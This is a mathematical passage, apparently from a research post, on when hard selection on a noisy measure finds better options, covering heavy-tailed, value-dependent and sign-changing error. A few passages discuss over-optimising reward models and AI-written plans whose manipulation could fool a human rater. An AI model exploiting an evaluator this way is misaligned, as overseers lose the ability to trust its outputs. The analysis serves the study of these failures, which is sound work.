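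The lemma gives the number of options that pass, and the selected mean takes one more step, derived here. Count each option in proportion to its value, so that an option worth 3 counts three times as much as an option worth 1. Applying the lemma to this reweighted population shows that the total value of the passing options is about E[V^(α+1)] × P(M > t). Dividing by the number that pass gives

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V^(α+1)] / E[V^α].

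The gain is bounded. The limit of the selected mean exceeds E[V] unless all options have the same value, and it is larger when α is larger, meaning when extreme error factors are rarer. If V is exponential with mean 1, the selected mean tends to α + 1. For α = 2, this is E[V³]/E[V²] = 6/2 = 3. If V is lognormal with τ = 1 and α = 2, the limit is e^2.5, or about 12.2, compared with an average of 1.65. If the same errors were shuffled at random, the selected means would return to 1 and 1.65.

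The mean true value of the selected options can level off early as the threshold rises. In this example, V is again exponential and M is exactly Pareto, with P(M > x) = 1/x² for x above 1. At a threshold of 2, 30 percent of the options pass, and their mean V is 2.09. At a threshold of 5, 8 percent pass, with a mean of 2.82. At a threshold of 10, 2 percent pass, with a mean of 2.995, and a higher threshold cannot raise the mean above 3.

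The independent-error theory already covers this result on the log scale. The logarithm of a Pareto factor is exponentially distributed, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a plateau for exponential error. Gui and colleagues' formula weights each option by e^(λ × value) when scores are extreme. Substituting log V for the value and α for λ gives a weight of V^α.

Bobbia and Stoev (2026), in *On the optimal prediction of extreme events*, derive the same weights while studying how to forecast rare events such as large solar flares. They use models in which one heavy-tailed factor multiplies several other quantities, and prove that when the product is extreme, the distribution of the other quantities converges to their original distribution reweighted by the α-th power. Applied to the pair (U, M), this result implies that the whole distribution of values among the selected options converges, as well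 as its mean. For V exponential with mean 1 and α = 2, the original density e^(−v) becomes v²e^(−v)/2. Under that density, about 8 percent of the selected options are worth less than 1, the population average, compared with 63 percent of all options.

### What the lemma requires

The lemma is usually stated for a slightly wider class of tails for M, called regularly varying, where P(M > x) = L(x)/x^α and L(cx)/L(x) tends to 1 as x grows, for every c > 0. L can be a constant or a logarithm, for example. The lemma also assumes that E[V^(α+ε)] is finite for some ε > 0. Because the selected mean involves one more power of V, the corresponding condition for the limit above is that E[V^(α+1+ε)] is finite. Exponential and lognormal values satisfy this for every α.

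If L tends to a constant, as it does for a Pareto M, the extra ε is unnecessary, and it is enough that E[V^α] is finite. Denisov and Zwart (2007), in *On a theorem of Breiman and a class of random difference equations*, note that several researchers had found this independently. They also asked how far the condition could be weakened for other functions L, and constructed examples in which E[V^α] is finite and V has a lighter tail than M, but the lemma is false. In one of them, M has the density 1/(x² log x) for large x, so α = 1, and the distribution of V is so uneven that combinations of a fairly large value and a fairly large error factor add substantially to the number of high scores.

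*Asymptotics of randomly weighted sums without moment conditions of random weights* (Gao, Konstantinides and colleagues, 2026) replaces moment conditions with direct comparisons between tails. The paper is about insurance risk, where the aim is to estimate the chance of ruin, which requires the probability of a large product or sum. When the aim is instead to find good options, an infinite moment affects how much selection can achieve. If E[V^α] is finite and E[V^(α+1)] is infinite, the selected mean grows without bound as selection gets stronger.

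Independence matters more. Cui and Wang study factors that depend on each other in a particular way: for large x,

P(M > x | V = v) ≈ s(v) × P(M > x),

where s(v) measures how prone options worth v are to extreme error factors. The constant in the lemma then becomes E[s(V)V^α], and the same reweighting step turns the limit of the selected mean into

E[s(V)V^(α+1)] / E[s(V)V^α].

Suppose again that V is exponential with mean 1 and α = 2, but that s(v) = 2e^(−v). Nearly worthless options then get extreme error factors twice as often as the average option, and options worth 3 get them a tenth as often. The limit falls from 3 to 1.5. With the steeper s(v) = 4e^(−3v), it falls to 0.75, which is worse than the mean of 1 from picking at random, even though every value is positive. A percentage error that is larger for poor options can therefore undo good options' advantage. A health ministry might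 face this if its weakest programmes also kept the worst records.

### Error factors with even heavier tails

If the tail of M falls more slowly than every power of x, hard selection eventually becomes useless. Here α = 0, the tail is slowly varying, and the limit formula reduces to E[V], the mean without selection. On the log scale this is catastrophic Goodhart again, because log M is heavy-tailed.

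For example, suppose the chance that M exceeds 10^k is 1/(1 + k). At a threshold of 10¹⁰, an option worth 10 passes with probability 1/10 and an option worth 1 with probability 1/11, so the better option is only 10% more likely to pass, despite being worth ten times as much. At a threshold of 10¹⁰⁰, it is only 1% more likely to pass. Few people would keep using such a measure, however, because an option worth 1 would have a 1 in 11 chance of scoring above ten billion.

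The selected mean returns to E[V] if E[V^(1+ε)] is finite for some ε > 0. Without this condition, the average of log V can return to its unselected level while the average of V does not. Suppose that for large x, P(M > x) = 1/(log x)³ and P(V > x) = 1/(x (log x)²). V barely has a finite mean, and the catastrophic theorem applied to logarithms shows that the average of log V returns to its unselected level. Almost all the selected options are ordinary, but a tiny minority supply nearly all the value. Options with V > t and M ≥ 1 all pass, and they contribute at least P(M ≥ 1)/log t to the mean value across all options. Only about 1/(log t)³ of options pass, so the selected mean grows at least as fast as a multiple of (log t)².

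### True values with the heavier power law

When V has the heavier power-law tail, the lemma applies with V and M exchanged. Suppose P(V > x) is close to c/x^β with β above 1, so that V has a finite mean, and E[M^(β+ε)] is finite for some ε above zero. The error factor among high scorers then settles into a fixed distribution, and true value keeps a fixed share of the selected options' total score:

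E[V | U ≥ t] / E[U | U ≥ t] → E[M^(β−1)] / E[M^β].

For β = 2 and lognormal error with s = 0.2, the share is 94 percent. With s = 1 it is 22 percent, or 37 percent after dividing all scores by the mean of M to remove the bias. In each case, once the threshold is high enough, raising it tenfold raises the selected mean about tenfold.

Two power laws can also be close to each other, and then the outcome lies somewhere between a fixed share and a plateau. If V and M are both exactly Pareto with a minimum of 1, the expected value at each score has a simple formula that depends only on the difference between the two indices. (On the log scale, both are exponential, so the log value has an exponential density cut off at log u.)

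| Index β of V, where M has index α | E[V given U = u] | At score 100 | At score 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α − 1 | (u + 1)/2 | 50.5 | 5,000 |
| α | (u − 1)/log u | 21.5 | 1,086 |
| α + ½ | √u | 10 | 100 |
| α + 1 | u log u/(u − 1) | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| α + 2 | 2u/(u + 1) | 1.98 | 2.00 |

With equal indices, the real share of the score shrinks, but only in proportion to 1/log u. Breiman's lemma does not cover this case, because E[V^α] and E[M^α] are both infinite. Embrechts and Goldie showed in *On closure and factorization properties of subexponential and related distributions* that the product still has a power-law tail with the same index. When V's index is between α and α + 1, V has the lighter tail, but its expected value still grows without limit, as a power of the score. It levels off only if V's index exceeds α by more than 1. The catastrophic theorem for independent error likewise requires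 V's tail to be lighter by more than a linear factor.

The next table lists the cases. In each one, V is positive with a finite mean and M is independent of V. The last column gives sufficient conditions.

| Tail of M | Tail of V | Selected mean as t rises | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighter than every power law | any, with no upper bound | grows without limit | none |
| lognormal | lognormal | grows roughly as t^ρ | none |
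| power law, index α | lighter | tends to E[V^(α+1)] / E[V^α] | E[V^(α+1+ε)] finite; for a Pareto M, E[V^(α+1)] finite |
| Pareto, index α | Pareto, index β between α and α + 1 | grows roughly as t^(1+α−β) | β above 1 |
| lighter than V's | power law, index β | a fixed share of the mean score | β above 1 and E[M^(β+ε)] finite |
| slowly varying | lighter | returns to E[V] | E[V^(1+ε)] finite |

The choice between a lognormal and a power law for V can matter as much as the size of the error. In the comments on GiveWell's follow-up post, Karnofsky defended a lognormal distribution for the number of lives that donations save. Toby Ord thought its upper tail was too thin, citing the eradication of smallpox and the Green Revolution in agriculture, and preferred a mixture that included something like a power law. Suppose the error is lognormal with s = 1. If V is lognormal with τ = 1, its expected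 value at a score of 10,000 is 128. If V is instead Pareto with β = 2 and a minimum of 1, which has a similar average, the expected value at that score is about 2,230. At a score of 100, the two expected values are 12.8 and 22. The choice of distribution therefore changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.7 for good programmes and about 17 for programmes that seem to be among the best ever.

Ord also objected that the lognormal leaves out programmes that do harm. A power law on positive values leaves them out too, and their negative values have no logarithms.

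## Additive error: find the value at which the spread is greatest

Additive noise needs no logarithms. The model is

U = V + σ(V) × Z,

where Z is standard normal and independent of V. The noise averages zero at every true value, and only its spread, σ(V), depends on how good the option is. The spread could rise with the value, as in proportional error, or it could fall, or peak somewhere in between. If the spread is constant, normal noise is the safe case in which harder selection keeps finding better options. If the spread varies, normal noise no longer gives that protection, and hard selection can lead to whichever value has the noisiest measurements.

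### Why spread outweighs value

Gui and colleagues proved this for bounded values. Suppose σ is continuous and largest at a single value v*, and the population includes options worth v* or very close to it. Then the expected value of an option with score s tends to v* as s grows, and the average value of the best-of-N winner tends to v* as N grows. If σ rises with the value throughout, v* is the highest attainable value and hard selection picks the best options, but if σ falls throughout, it picks the worst. Whenever v* is below the population average, very hard selection does worse than a random pick.

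The reason is visible in the formula for the normal density. For an option worth v, the logarithm of the density at score s is, up to a constant,

−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²) − log σ(v).

At large s the first term dominates, because it grows with s² while the second grows only in proportion to s. The first term depends on an option's value only through its spread, whereas the second depends on the value directly. If every option has the same spread, the first term is the same for all of them and cancels, so the second term favours the highest value. If the spreads differ, the first term outweighs the other terms at a high enough score.

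Even a slightly larger spread can make a worse option the more likely source of a high score, though the score may have to be very high. For example, one option is worth 1 and its noise has a standard deviation of 1, while another is worthless and its noise has a standard deviation of 1.1. A score of 5 is 11 times as likely to come from the better option, and a score of 10 is still 2.5 times as likely. At a score of about 11, the two options are equally likely sources. At a score of 20, the worthless option is nearly 4 million times as likely to be the source. If the worthless option's noise had a standard deviation of 2, the two would be equally likely at a score of about 2.8.

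Gui and colleagues first prove that the options behind an extreme score s have nearly the largest spread. When an error is bigger than every spread in the population, a wider normal distribution makes that error more likely. The advantage of a wider spread grows like e^(c·s²) for some positive c, whereas differences in value between the options can change the odds only by a factor of the order of e^(k·s), because the values are bounded. They then use the fact that σ is continuous and has only one maximum to show that these options must have values close to v*.

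The next table shows the expected value at three scores when V is uniform between 0 and 1, so that a random pick is worth 0.5 on average. (Each figure is an average of v from 0 to 1, weighted by the density of the score.)

| Spread σ(v) | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every option | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1 |
| rises from 1 to 2 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1 |
| falls from 2 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0 |
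| 2 for options worth 0.5, falling to 1 at both ends | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.5 |

The rising spread does slightly better than the constant one at scores of 5 and 10, even though it adds noise to nearly every measurement. In the last row, the selected options are no better than a random pick, as in catastrophic Goodhart, although every error is normally distributed with mean zero.

If several values share the largest spread, their s² terms are equal, so the next term determines the limit, which is the highest of those values. Exponential noise behaves much like normal noise, except that the spread enters the log-likelihood at order s and the value's contribution does not grow with s. With power-law noise, by contrast, the spread changes the odds only by a fixed factor, so the limit is a weighted average, as with Pareto error factors.

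For answers that are simply right or wrong, Gui and colleagues give a version that needs no assumption about the error. The odds that an answer with a given score is right equal the overall odds that an answer is right, multiplied by the ratio of the density of right answers' scores to the density of wrong answers' scores at that score. If the wrong answers' scores have the heavier tail, nearly all the very top scorers are wrong, even when right answers score higher on average. If both tails fall off in the same way, the group with the wider spread predominates among the top scorers. The difference in averages matters only when the spreads are equal too.

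### Which options are noisiest?

So the shape of σ has to come from knowledge of the measure. Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, gave reasons for more than one shape. In their example, a person rates AI-written plans for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. They expected more complicated or more heavily optimised plans to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to evaluate. Such plans could turn out very well or very badly, so the spread is largest at both ends of the range, and selection favours whichever end is noisier. But they added that some very good plans might be easier to evaluate, because people can check a formal proof efficiently.

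The second possibility is reassuring for a proof checker, which rejects bad proofs as reliably as it accepts good ones, so the spread is small everywhere. But if the rater judged excellent plans accurately and mediocre plans badly, extreme scores would go mostly to mediocre plans.

A review posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argued that independence is implausible because a proxy behaves differently outside the situations for which people chose it. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike copies of people than actual people. The review said the same of an expert's judgment of a plan full of superhumanly clever manipulation. These errors are not centred on zero, so the model above doesn't describe them exactly, but they suggest that the largest errors may belong to options with ordinary or low value. In that case, the problem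 resembles the third and fourth rows of the table more than the second.

### A noisy band in the middle

A comment under the post also tries to do without independence, saying it would not be surprising if a light-tailed error at each value of V, together with a reasonably well-behaved V, were enough to rule out catastrophic Goodhart. Another comment gives a counterexample in which V is standard normal, options worth between −1 and 1 have normal noise with variance 4, and all other options have no noise. The commenter gives the limit of the selected mean as 0, but qualifies this with "I think".

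The limit is 1, the upper edge of the noisy band. At a threshold of 10, an option outside the band passes only if it is really worth 10 or more, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. About 4 in 10 million options pass from inside the band, so practically all those that pass come from there. Selection still favours better options within the band, because the noise there is normal, has a constant spread and is independent of V. The options that pass therefore average more than 0, which by symmetry is the average of a random draw from the band. An option worth 1 needs an error of 4.5 standard deviations to pass and one worth −1 needs 5.5, so the better option is about 180 times as likely to pass. This advantage grows with the threshold, so the selected options increasingly concentrate near 1.

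Gui and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly cover this example because V is unbounded, σ jumps at the edges of the band, and every value inside the band ties for the largest spread. The same reasoning still applies, with the value breaking the tie. The next table compares the selected mean with what it would be if every option had noise of variance 4.

| Threshold | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
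| Noise only between −1 and 1 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Noise for every option | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 20 |

So the gain is bounded but not zero. The comment's worry is still a good one, because the noisy band greatly lowers the selected mean at thresholds people might use. The mean is 0.74 at a threshold of 1, which about 37 percent of options pass. It then drops to about 0.32 and does not return to 0.74 until the threshold is about 18, a score that fewer than one option in 10¹⁸ reaches. In practice, mild selection works better with this measure, and the limit of 1 is no help.

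The comment concludes more broadly from the example that, when V has even lighter tails than the error, success with light-tailed error is fragile and comes "for the wrong reason", because it depends on overestimating good options as much as bad ones. The comment is right about the mechanism. If every option has noise of variance 4, an option that scores 10 has an average value of 2 and an average error of 8. Better options come out ahead only because they need slightly less positive error than ordinary ones to reach a high score, so their errors must be able to get nearly as large. If the good options had no noise, they would lose to mediocre ones with large positive errors, even though the measure would be more accurate.

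The result is fragile in only one direction, though. Reducing the spread among the best options can ruin hard selection, but increasing it does not, as the earlier table shows. The result also depends on the noise in the band being large compared with the spread of V. If the noise had a standard deviation below 1, options truly worth t would eventually outnumber mediocre ones with an error near t, and the selected mean would grow without limit.

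Another comment under the post suggested averaging many independent evaluations to thin out heavy tails. The tails here are already light, but averaging k evaluations still helps, because it divides the standard deviation of the noise by √k. Five evaluations reduce it from 2 to 0.89, below the critical level of 1. With 20 evaluations, the selected mean at a threshold of 4 is about 4.2 instead of 0.32. The commenter doubted that truly independent evaluations are easy to get, since people who rate the same thing tend to make the same mistakes. Also, if V has an upper bound, averaging only makes the problem appear at rarer scores. It does not change the limit, because it shrinks every spread by the same factor and leaves the peak at the same value.

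### When the spread never falls

The suggestion that began this exchange becomes correct for normal noise if we add the condition that σ never falls as the value rises. Take two values c and d, with d higher. To reach the threshold t, an option worth c needs an error of (t − c)/σ(c) standard deviations, and an option worth d needs (t − d)/σ(d). Since σ(d) is at least as large as σ(c), the better option needs at least (d − c)/σ(c) fewer standard deviations. An option worth less than c needs even more standard deviations than one worth c. In a normal distribution, a fixed difference in standard deviations changes the odds of reaching the threshold by a growing factor as the threshold rises, so the share of selected options worth less than c goes to zero. The selected mean therefore approaches the highest attainable value, or grows without limit if there is none. This holds whatever the tail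 of V, provided its mean is finite.

Mild selection can still do harm under this condition. Suppose half of all options are worth 1, with a spread of 0.1, and half are worth 2, with a spread of 10. At a threshold of 0.5, all the options worth 1 pass, but bad luck eliminates 44 percent of the better ones. The selected mean is 1.36, compared with 1.5 for a random pick. At a threshold of 2, only the better options pass. Here the harder selection is the safer one. (Purely proportional error on positive values avoids the problem, because a better option is then more likely to pass any positive threshold.)

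How fast does the selected value grow when V has no upper bound? Let V be the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so that its density falls like e^(−v²/2), and let σ(v) = v^γ with γ above 0. A very high score u can arise in many ways, and each way requires a rare option, a rare error or some of both. For an option worth v, with v much smaller than u, the two kinds of rarity add up on the log scale to about

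v²/2 + u²/(2v^(2γ)).

The first term measures how rare the option is, and the second how rare its error is. A better option is rarer, but its larger spread makes the necessary error less remarkable. The likeliest explanation minimises the sum. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = γu²/v^(2γ+1), and so

v = (√γ × u)^(1/(1+γ)).

The true values behind a score of u cluster around this point with a standard deviation of about 1/√(2(1+γ)). This does not grow with u, so the expected value follows the same curve. With γ = 1 the expected value grows like √u, as found earlier for a spread equal to the true value. With any γ above 0 it grows without limit, but more slowly than in proportion to the score, whereas with a constant spread it would grow in proportion.

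A steep spread inflates the scores, so a score of 100 is not equally rare for every measure. Comparing the measures at that score therefore doesn't show that a steep spread makes selection less effective. The last column below compares them at the same strength of selection, with the threshold set so that one option in a million passes.

| Spread σ(v) | Growth of expected value | Expected value at score 100 | Mean value of the top one in a million |
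|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u/2 | 50 | 3.6 |
| √v | 0.79 × u^(2/3) | 17 | 3.6 |
| v | u^(1/2) | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| v² | 1.12 × u^(1/3) | 5.2 | 4.1 |

A perfect measure would give 5.1 in the last column. The thresholds behind that column are about 6.9, 9.8, 15 and 47. With σ(v) = v², an option worth 4 has noise with a standard deviation of 16, yet selection on that measure finds better options than selection with a standard deviation of 1 for every option. The noise carries information because only a good option can be overestimated by so much. But the scores are poor estimates of value, since an option that scores 47 is worth only about 4.

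### Heavy error made from light parts

A spread that falls with the value has the opposite effect. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example in which the scale of the error shrinks as the true value rises, and hard selection drives the true value of the selected options to 0. In a simple case, V is exponential with mean 1, and the error of an option worth v is exponential with mean 1/v. An option worth 0.01 has an average error of 100, while one worth 10 has an average error of 0.1. Nearly everything that passes a high threshold t is close to worthless, and the selected mean falls roughly as 1/t.

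In this example, each option's error is exponential and so has a light tail, but the errors across the whole population have a heavy tail, which comes entirely from mixing options with different error scales. The chance that a random option's error exceeds x is 1/(1 + x), a power law with a tail so heavy that the average error is infinite. If V instead follows a gamma distribution with shape k, the error's tail falls roughly as 1/x^k and the selected mean as k/t, so a heavier tail makes the selected mean fall faster. Majka and El-Mhamdi likewise found that the speed of over-optimisation in their example depends on how heavy-tailed the error is.

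The mirror image of the example also has a heavy-tailed error, so the heavy tail alone does not explain the failure. Let V again be exponential with mean 1, but give an option worth v an exponential error with mean v instead of 1/v, so that better options tend to have larger errors. The negative log of the probability of drawing an option worth v with an error of x is about v + x/v, which is smallest at v = √x, where it equals 2√x. The chance that the error of a random option exceeds x therefore falls roughly as e^(−2√x), which is slower than every exponential. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* lists tails of this type among the subexponential ones. V's own tail, e^(−x), is far lighter, so if the error were independent of V, all the conditions for catastrophic Goodhart would hold.

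Yet hard selection works. At a score of u, the same calculation gives a rarity of v + (u − v)/v, or v + u/v − 1, which is smallest at v = √u. A more exact calculation puts the expected value at about √u + ¼ and the selected mean at about √t + ¾. (The score here is V multiplied by one plus an exponential factor, so the theory of multiplicative error also predicts growth without limit.)

Shuffling the errors at random among the options, as in the lognormal example, isolates the effect of dependence.

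| Error of an option worth v | Selected mean at threshold 10 | At threshold 100 | As t rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| exponential with mean v | 3.9 | 10.8 | grows like √t |
| the same errors, shuffled | 1.6 | 1.1 | returns to 1 |
| exponential with mean 1/v | 0.10 | 0.01 | falls to 0 |

The first two rows have identical errors overall and opposite outcomes, so a heavy overall tail does not settle whether hard selection works.

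Normal noise can produce the same pattern. When σ(v) = v^γ and V has a normal-type tail, the overall error has a tail of roughly exp(−c·x^(2/(1+γ))) for some constant c. This tail is heavy when γ > 1. For σ(v) = v², the errors look heavy-tailed and V does not, but the selected value still grows as the cube root of the score.

Maier and colleagues read this line of work as showing that the kind of Goodhart effect depends critically on the tail of the error. They explain that as optimisation goes on, models with large errors increasingly dominate and the goal is "dwarfed in comparison". Both happen in the mirror example. An option that scores 100 has a true value of about 10 and an error of about 90, and at a score of 10,000 the true value is only about 1 percent of the total. But the true value has risen from about 10 to 100, so harder selection still finds better options, as it does with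 lognormal error.

Knowing that the overall error is light-tailed isn't enough to predict the result of hard selection either. With the noisy band, the population's errors are a mixture of zeros and normal errors with variance 4, which is as light-tailed as normal error. If these errors were independent of the true value, the gain would be unlimited, but because they depend on it, the limit is 1. When values are bounded and the spread of the normal error falls as the value rises, the overall error is also light-tailed, yet hard selection ends at the worst option.

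These cases seem to conflict with another of Majka and El-Mhamdi's findings, that dependence does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect when the goal and the error both have light tails. Their result covers only goals and errors that are jointly normal, a much narrower class than light-tailed variables in general. If V and X are jointly normal, the average error may rise or fall with V, but its spread is the same at every value of V. With means of zero, the expected value is then a straight line through zero,

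E[V | U = u] = u × (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U),

and selection keeps paying as long as score and value are positively correlated. The result therefore doesn't cover errors whose spread changes with the value.

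## When values can be negative

Many choices include harmful options, such as a reform that leaves people poorer or a takeover that ruins the buyer. When the error is a percentage of the true value, its spread grows with |V|, the distance of the true value from zero, so it is as large for a great harm as for an equally great benefit. A very bad option can then score as high as a very good one if the error is large enough to turn a negative value into a positive score.

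Gui and colleagues write this case as S = R(1 + ε), where S is the score, R the true value and ε normal noise. In the notation used so far, this is U = V(1 + ε). Hard selection converges on the value whose score has the largest spread, which here is the end of the range further from zero. If |r_min| > r_max, meaning that the worst option is further below zero than the best is above it, best-of-N converges on the worst option.

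Suppose V is −2 or +1 with equal chance and ε is standard normal. A random pick is worth −0.5 on average. The scores of good options have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of bad options have mean −2 and standard deviation 2.

| Score or threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at exactly this score | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0 | −1.30 | −1.93 |
| Selected mean at this threshold | 0.62 | 0.36 | −0.50 | −1.64 | −1.97 |
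| Options that pass | 1 in 11 | 1 in 69 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 7,600 | 1 in 63,000 |

At a score of 2, the odds are 9 to 1 that the option is good, the highest odds at any score. The odds are even at a score of about 4.4, which only about one draw in 2,000 exceeds. At a score of 6, they are 45 to 1 that the option is bad. With a threshold of 4, the mean value of the selected options has fallen back to −0.5, the same as for a random pick, because good and bad options both need an error of three standard deviations to pass and so are equally likely to do so. Any higher threshold gives a worse mean than picking at random.

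The same comparison works for other numbers. Let the good options be worth a and the bad ones −b, with b larger than a, and let the noise have a standard deviation of c times |V|. The two kinds are equally likely to pass at the threshold

t = 2ab / (b − a),

where each needs an error of (a + b) / (c(b − a)) standard deviations. With b = 2a and c = 1 this gives the three standard deviations above. If the error is 20 percent instead of 100 percent, it gives 15, and nobody will ever draw enough options to see the reversal. If b is only 1.1 times a, it gives 21 even with an error of 100 percent. But if the bad options are ten times as bad as the good ones are good, it gives 1.2, and selection is already useless when one option in nine passes.

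The number never falls below 1/c, however lopsided the values are, because 1/c is the error needed to raise a negative value to a score of zero. There is therefore no danger if the percentage error cannot change a value's sign, as with a lognormal factor.

Errors above 100 percent are common when the value is a difference between two large sums. Suppose a project has benefits of 100 and costs of 110, and an analyst estimates each with an independent error of 20 percent. The net value is −10 and its error has a standard deviation of about 30, so the project looks worthwhile more than a third of the time. In such cases the spread of the error grows with the gross sums, so large projects have a large spread whether they do good or harm.

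### Values without a best or a worst

If V is normal with mean zero, it has no limit in either direction, and options worth v and −v are equally common and have errors with the same spread. To reach a score u, an option worth v needs an error of u/v − 1 standard deviations, while one worth −v needs u/v + 1, so the harmful option always needs two more. If ε is standard normal, an option worth −10 is about 500 million times less likely than one worth 10 to produce a score of 100. This is why the expected value kept rising with the score in the earlier example with standard normal values and a spread equal to |V|.

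Gui and colleagues checked this by simulation, with values that were either normal or uniform between −√3 and √3, and with errors ranging from about a third of the value to 1.7 times the value. In all runs, the winner's average value was highest at the largest budget tried, 512 draws. They conclude that whether selection fails depends on which level of value supplies most of the very high scores, and that an error spread that grows with |V| is not enough to make it fail.

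The tie-break is weaker when V has power-law tails. Suppose both tails fall as 1/x² with the same constant, and ε is again standard normal. Applying Breiman's lemma to each tail, with the roles of V and the error factor exchanged, shows that about 4 percent of the selected options remain harmful however high the threshold t is. Those options are worth about −2.2t on average. The mean value of all selected options is still close to t, so selection helps on average, but someone who makes a single choice has about a 1 in 26 chance of picking a harmful option, and the average harm is more than twice the benefit they could expect from selecting.

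The outcome reverses when the left tail of V is wider. Let half the options be positive, distributed like the upper half of a standard normal, and let the other half be negative and spread out twice as far. A random pick is worth −0.40. The next table compares this population with the symmetric one, using an error with a standard deviation of |V| in both. (Each figure comes from numerical integration over the possible values.)

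| Expected value at score | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally wide | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Negative side twice as wide | 1.2 | 0.6 | −2.2 | −5.5 | −15 |

In the second population, a moderately high score is still a good sign. Only about one option in 12,000 scores above 10, and about one in 500,000 scores above 15, so someone who selects mildly would not notice a problem.

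To find which side wins at extreme scores, add the rarity of the option and the rarity of its error on the log scale, as for a spread of v^γ in the last section. If the values on one side have a normal-type tail with scale τ, and the error there is c times |V|, the cheapest way to reach a score u has a total rarity of about

v²/(2τ²) + u²/(2c²v²), which is smallest at v² = τu/c, where it equals u/(cτ).

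Nearly all the extreme scores come from the side with the larger product cτ. In the example, τ is 2 on the negative side and 1 on the positive side, so the selected mean falls without limit, roughly as −√(2t). The negative side can have the larger product because its tail is wider or because the percentage error is larger for harmful options. If people hide or misreport harm more than benefit, the error may be larger for harmful options even where the values are symmetric.

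With power laws, a moderately larger number of harmful options does not have the same effect. In the 1/x² example, harmful options of each size would have to be 13 times as common as beneficial ones before the selected mean turned negative at high thresholds. But if the left tail falls as a smaller power of x than the right, harmful options eventually outweigh beneficial ones as the threshold rises.

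### Worse than catastrophic

Here the selected mean can fall without limit, which is much worse than catastrophic Goodhart, where it only returns to the unselected average. Majka and El-Mhamdi would class this unlimited fall as strong Goodhart. In their own example the values were never negative, so the selected mean could fall no lower than zero.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the name "catastrophic" for this reason. One of the post's authors replied that they had been thinking of "catastrophic forgetting", where a model trained on a new task loses an old skill entirely. The author added that a random outcome may be terrible if what is selected is a very capable AI, and that the authors could not think of a simple assumption about how error depends on value that would give a limit of minus infinity. Proportional error with a longer left tail seems to be a fairly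 simple one.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows in a solved exercise that such a limit is possible even when the measure is unbiased at every true value. The solution uses errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative and that grow fast enough as the value falls. For example, suppose V is Laplace-distributed (exponential on both sides of zero), options worth zero or more have no error, and an option worth −v has an error of plus or minus v + v². Half of the options worth −10 then score 100. At a threshold of 100, an option passes if it is worth at least 100, or if it is worth −10 or less and its error is positive. The first case is about 10³⁹ times rarer, so the selected mean is about −11. According to the solution, the method works for any distribution of V with a finite mean and no lower bound, even if the left tail is not the wider one, as long as the errors grow fast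 enough.

### High value among very low scores

Normal noise is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. If the best options have the noisiest scores, they also receive the largest underestimates, and some end up at the bottom of the ranking.

If we reverse the signs in the two-value example, options are worth +2 or −1, and every figure in its first row applies to the score of the opposite sign. At a score of −6, the expected value is +1.93 and the odds are 45 to 1 that the option is good. A rule that discards every option scoring below −6 removes about 110 times as many good options as bad ones.

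This can happen without negative values. In the earlier example, where V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the spread of the noise rises from 1 to 2, the expected value is 0.79 at a score of −5, almost as high as at a score of 5. It is lowest, about 0.43, at scores just below zero. The top 1 percent of scorers are worth 0.81 on average and the bottom 1 percent are worth 0.68, compared with 0.5 for the whole population. Discarding the bottom 1 percent as obvious failures therefore throws away options that are, on average, better than most of those kept. It would be better to measure them again.

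Medical statisticians call this pattern a "hook" in the ROC curve, which plots the share of diseased patients that a test flags against the share of healthy patients that it flags, as the cut-off changes. If the diseased group's scores are far more spread out than the healthy group's, the curve dips below the chance line when the cut-off is very low, because the few patients left unflagged are disproportionately diseased. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating the confidence ratings that readers of medical images give, treats extreme hooks as unrealistic, citing Pan and Metz's observation that hooks do not appear in curves fitted to reliable data sets.

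That is a reason to be cautious about assuming that low scores hide good options. But a radiologist who sees something very strange can rate it as suspicious, whichever way it is strange, and so remove the hook before anyone records a score. Trial estimates and reward model outputs have no such step. The effect also requires errors large enough to push good options below bad ones. If the values and the error factor are all positive, the lowest scores are close to zero and go mostly to low-value options.

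### Why logarithms don't help

Logarithms turned proportional error on positive values into independent error. Negative numbers have no logarithm, and each way around this fails.

Taking log |U| gives log |V| + log |M|, with M = 1 + ε, but it drops the sign, which is what is in doubt. A high log |U| is as consistent with a large harm as with a large benefit. Keeping the sign and compressing only the size, as some analysts do with data on profits and losses, leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N depends only on the ranks of the scores, so it picks the same options as before.

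Adding a constant to make every value positive doesn't work either. If we add 3 to the values and scores in the two-value example, the options are worth 1 and 4, but their errors still have standard deviations of 2 and 1. The standard deviation is now 200 percent of the value for the worse option and 25 percent for the better one. The error factor is no longer independent of the value, so the results for multiplicative error don't apply.

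### What to check

Before selecting hard on a measure that can overrate harmful options, one needs to know whether the spread of its error grows with V or with |V|. If it grows with |V|, one also needs to know which tail of V is longer. The table gives the limits for normal noise and bounded values, where the longer tail is the end of the range further from zero.

| Spread of the error | Longer tail of V | Extremely high scores come from | Extremely low scores come from |
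|---|---|---|---|
| rises with V throughout | either | the best options | the best options |
| proportional to \|V\| | right | the best options | the best options |
| proportional to \|V\| | neither | the best options | the worst options |
| proportional to \|V\| | left | the worst options | the worst options |

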